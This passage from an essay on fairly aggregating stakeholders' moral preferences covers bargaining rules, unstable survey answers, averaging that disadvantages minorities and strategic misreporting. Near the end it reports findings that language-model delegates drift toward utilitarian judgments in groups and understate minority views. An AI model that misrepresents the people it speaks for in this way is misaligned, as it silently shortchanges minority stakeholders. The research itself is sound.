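The study also provides little evidence about moral disagreement. All three groups want cheaper visits and longer lives, and their gains can be measured in the same units, whereas the camps in the hospital disagree about what a good outcome is. Someone who would split savings evenly between neighbourhoods might not think that a moral view they reject deserves an equal gain. Because the groups were equally large, the results don't show how much extra say a larger group should have. Participants also couldn't choose a lottery, which the Nash rule often recommends. All of them were American crowdworkers who had passed a chart-reading test that only 20% of test-takers passed.

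The disagreement point, which is what each group gets without a deal, was also fixed. The paper sets it at one but counts gains from zero. The even split wins either way in the example above, but a disagreement point that differed between groups could change the result. Suppose groups 2 and 3 would each save $50 without a deal, and group 1 would save nothing. The even split then gives gains of 51, 1 and 1, with a product of 51, while proposal two gives 1, 51 and 51, with a product of 2,601. The Nash rule would choose proposal two, which almost ignores group 1. It is unknown whether people would follow the rule in that case.

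The choice of rule will often make no difference. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets and found that the two rules gave different results in only 1.5% of 98,694 everyday dilemmas and 0.7% of 12,600 comparisons from the Moral Machine, the experiment on self-driving cars. They describe these figures as rough because the rate depends heavily on how one turns opinions into numbers.

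### The same question on another day

All these rules take the parties' views as given. Researchers who ask people the same moral question more than once often get different answers.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which repeated six of the choices with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated choice the same way each time. Participants gave something other than their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three contested choices, and 1% of the time or less on three where nearly everyone agreed.

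Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers in two randomly chosen sessions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since on the contested choices people took longer over the answers that broke their own pattern. They wavered most when they saw the two patients as about equally deserving.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the same case 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also modelled each person's reasoning in each session, and a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Models trained on a participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady participants than for the steadiest.

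Some of this change may be legitimate. Many participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most, but their choices alone don't show whether they were tired or had worked out what they thought. An AI should presumably follow a considered change of mind but not one caused by fatigue. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), four of 20 people changed their opinions while explaining them, and six said they were unsure.

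People's ratings can also change from one occasion to another or with the wording of a request. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets of the kind that developers use to train language models. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum score for harm when it was worded one way and zero when it was worded another way. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

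Random wavering pulls every measured share towards 50%. If each respondent gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, a camp with a true share *p* shows up in the survey as 0.14 + 0.72*p*. A family-first camp with 75% support would appear to have 68%, which is enough to switch the weighted sum's choice from A (the relatives get the diagnosis at once) to B (the compromise), because the threshold between them is 70%. A bigger survey would not correct this. The rule that follows the larger camp is less affected, since symmetric wavering shrinks a majority without reversing it.

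One side sometimes wavers more than the other, though. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the hospital, if the family-first camp had a true majority of 55% and only its members wavered, 14% of the time, its support would appear to be 47%.

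Removing people who answer inconsistently makes sense if they are there to detect harm, although Ghafouri and colleagues say this has not yet been shown to produce better models. It is harder to justify if they are stakeholders. A relative who can't decide who should hear a diagnosis first still has to live with the hospital's policy. The hospital could instead ask everyone several times and average each person's answers, which would count a wavering relative as partly on each side.

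Most of the participants asked about kidneys were laypeople facing an unfamiliar choice, and patients' relatives may have firmer views about their own families. But the participants wavered mostly on contested questions, which are the ones for which a hospital needs an aggregation rule.

### When the survey is three points out

Even if everyone's view were steady, a survey would reach only some of the stakeholders. Suppose 51% of stakeholders are in the family-first camp and the hospital surveys a random sample of about 1,070. In 95% of such surveys, the result will be between 48% and 54%, within three points of the truth.

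A rule with a threshold at 50% selects the smaller camp's policy whenever the survey puts the larger camp below 50%. If the larger camp's true share is 51%, this happens in 26% of surveys, because the standard error is about 1.53 points and 50% is 0.65 standard errors below the true share. It happens in 10% of surveys if the true share is 52%, and in 2.5% if it is 53%. If the true share is 51% and the hospital repeats the survey a year later, there is a 38% chance (2 × 0.26 × 0.74) that the two surveys lead to different policies, even if nobody has changed their mind.

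The weighted draw follows each camp with a probability equal to its measured share, and that probability would be off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. Out of 1,000 families, this error would change the policy for about 12. Under the threshold rule, survey error would change the policy for an average of about 260, because in about one survey in four it changes the policy for all 1,000.

The threshold rule's mistake has little effect on how many people are satisfied, since following 49% of stakeholders instead of 51% pleases nearly as many. But it reverses what every family experiences, and no one could give them a reason for the change.

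Standard training on human feedback is almost as abrupt when β is 0.01. If a survey finds 48% support for A, the model chooses A 0.03% of the time, but at 54% it chooses A practically always. The weighted sum and the Nash solution avoid this problem when B is available, since their choices change only when support is well away from 50%.

### How averaging shortchanges a minority

Even if a survey is perfect and people's views are steady, averaging those views can give a majority more than its share of influence. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. The system estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the number of lives saved, then averages these weights across the population. A self-driving car would choose the outcome that scores highest on the averaged weights.

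Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for a population with two groups whose members all agree among themselves. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in every direction, the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree: at 90° they disagree about half of all cases, and at 180° about all of them. The minority's share of the disputed cases is

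(angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

The table works this out for minorities of 30% and 45%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins | Disputes a 45% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 44% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 44% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 42% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 36% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 21% |

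Averaging hurts the minority most when its views differ most from the majority's. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's arrow cancels against part of the majority's, and the average points almost exactly where the majority wants. Chandak and colleagues cite this result as a reason to try proportional rules on the same data.

Averaging the two groups' weights and then scoring the outcomes gives the same answer as a weighted sum of the groups' scores, so the table also describes the weighted sum, at least for parties like these. A defender of the sum could reply that counting wins ignores how much each dispute matters to each group. A 30% minority wins a dispute when its scores for the two outcomes differ by more than 7/3 times as much as the majority's, so it wins the cases that matter most to it. This reply is fair if the groups' scores are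 comparable, but it offers little comfort to a minority that wins 4% of disputes.

### Reasons to lie

So far the parties have reported their views honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that no ordinary voting rule can guarantee this. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a broader theorem that covers voting with scores. It shows that unless one person dictates the result or only two outcomes are possible, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote. Neither theorem shows how often such situations arise or whether people would notice them.

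Under a weighted sum with no limit on scores, the most obvious way for a camp to lie is to exaggerate. Suppose the family-first camp has 40% of the weight. With honest scores, B wins with 0.7, against 0.6 for C (nothing until the patient consents) and 0.4 for A. If that camp says A is worth 2 to it instead of 1, A wins with 0.8. The other camp can then say that C is worth 2, which raises C to 1.2, and both camps can keep raising their scores indefinitely.

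Restricting scores to a scale from 0 to 1 stops the bidding, but the larger camp can still defeat the compromise by scoring B at 0, as dishonest delegates could in the moral parliament. The smaller camp cannot prevent this, because even if it scores B at 1, B's total is only 0.4, and C wins with 0.6.

Feffer and colleagues found the same advantage for the majority in their model. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own true view. If the reports settle where neither group could do better by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, the reports settle as long as the angle between the groups is below about 155°. Above that, each group always has a reason to change its report again. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to conspire, only to know roughly where the average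 lies and how large the groups are. But one person in a survey of a thousand can hardly move the average, so an organised campaign seems the more likely danger.

In bargaining, parties can instead lie about what they would get without a deal. Suppose the hospital's camps have equal weights and both would actually get 0. The Nash solution is B for certain. If the family-first camp falsely claims that sympathetic nurses would tell relatives anyway, an outcome worth 0.6 to it, the solution becomes a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. That camp's average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the other's drops to 0.47. If both camps claim a fallback worth 0.75, no policy or lottery gives both that much, and they lose a compromise that both wanted. The hospital can check some of these claims, for instance by asking the nurses, but it can't easily check how much a camp values its fallback.

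Drawing one person's ballot at random, as the weighted draw does, removes the reason to lie, because a ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. It also gives the minority its full proportional share. Feffer and colleagues note the usual complaints that this method leaves too much to chance and lets a stranger decide for everyone. They also consider taking the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying under that method, but in their two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

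### Delegates that don't lie

Using simulated delegates to bargain does not remove people's incentive to misreport their views. If a program calculates each delegate's position from fixed scores, no delegate can bluff, but the scores still come from people. A relative who knows that a delegate will bargain from a questionnaire has the same reason as before to understate how acceptable B is, or to invent a fallback. Training delegates on people's past choices makes misreporting harder, provided people made those choices without expecting anyone to use them this way.

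Delegates built from language models can also misrepresent people unintentionally. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models made more utilitarian judgments about moral dilemmas in groups than alone, so a delegate's judgments may shift once it joins the parliament.

The models' answers also tend to show less disagreement than people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 14 choices between kidney patients, 60 times each, and compared their answers with people's. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices, but they still did not express uncertainty as people do. If 17% of a hospital's stakeholders hold a minority view and only 3% of their delegates express it, a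 proportional rule will give that view 3% of the decisions, even if every delegate votes honestly.
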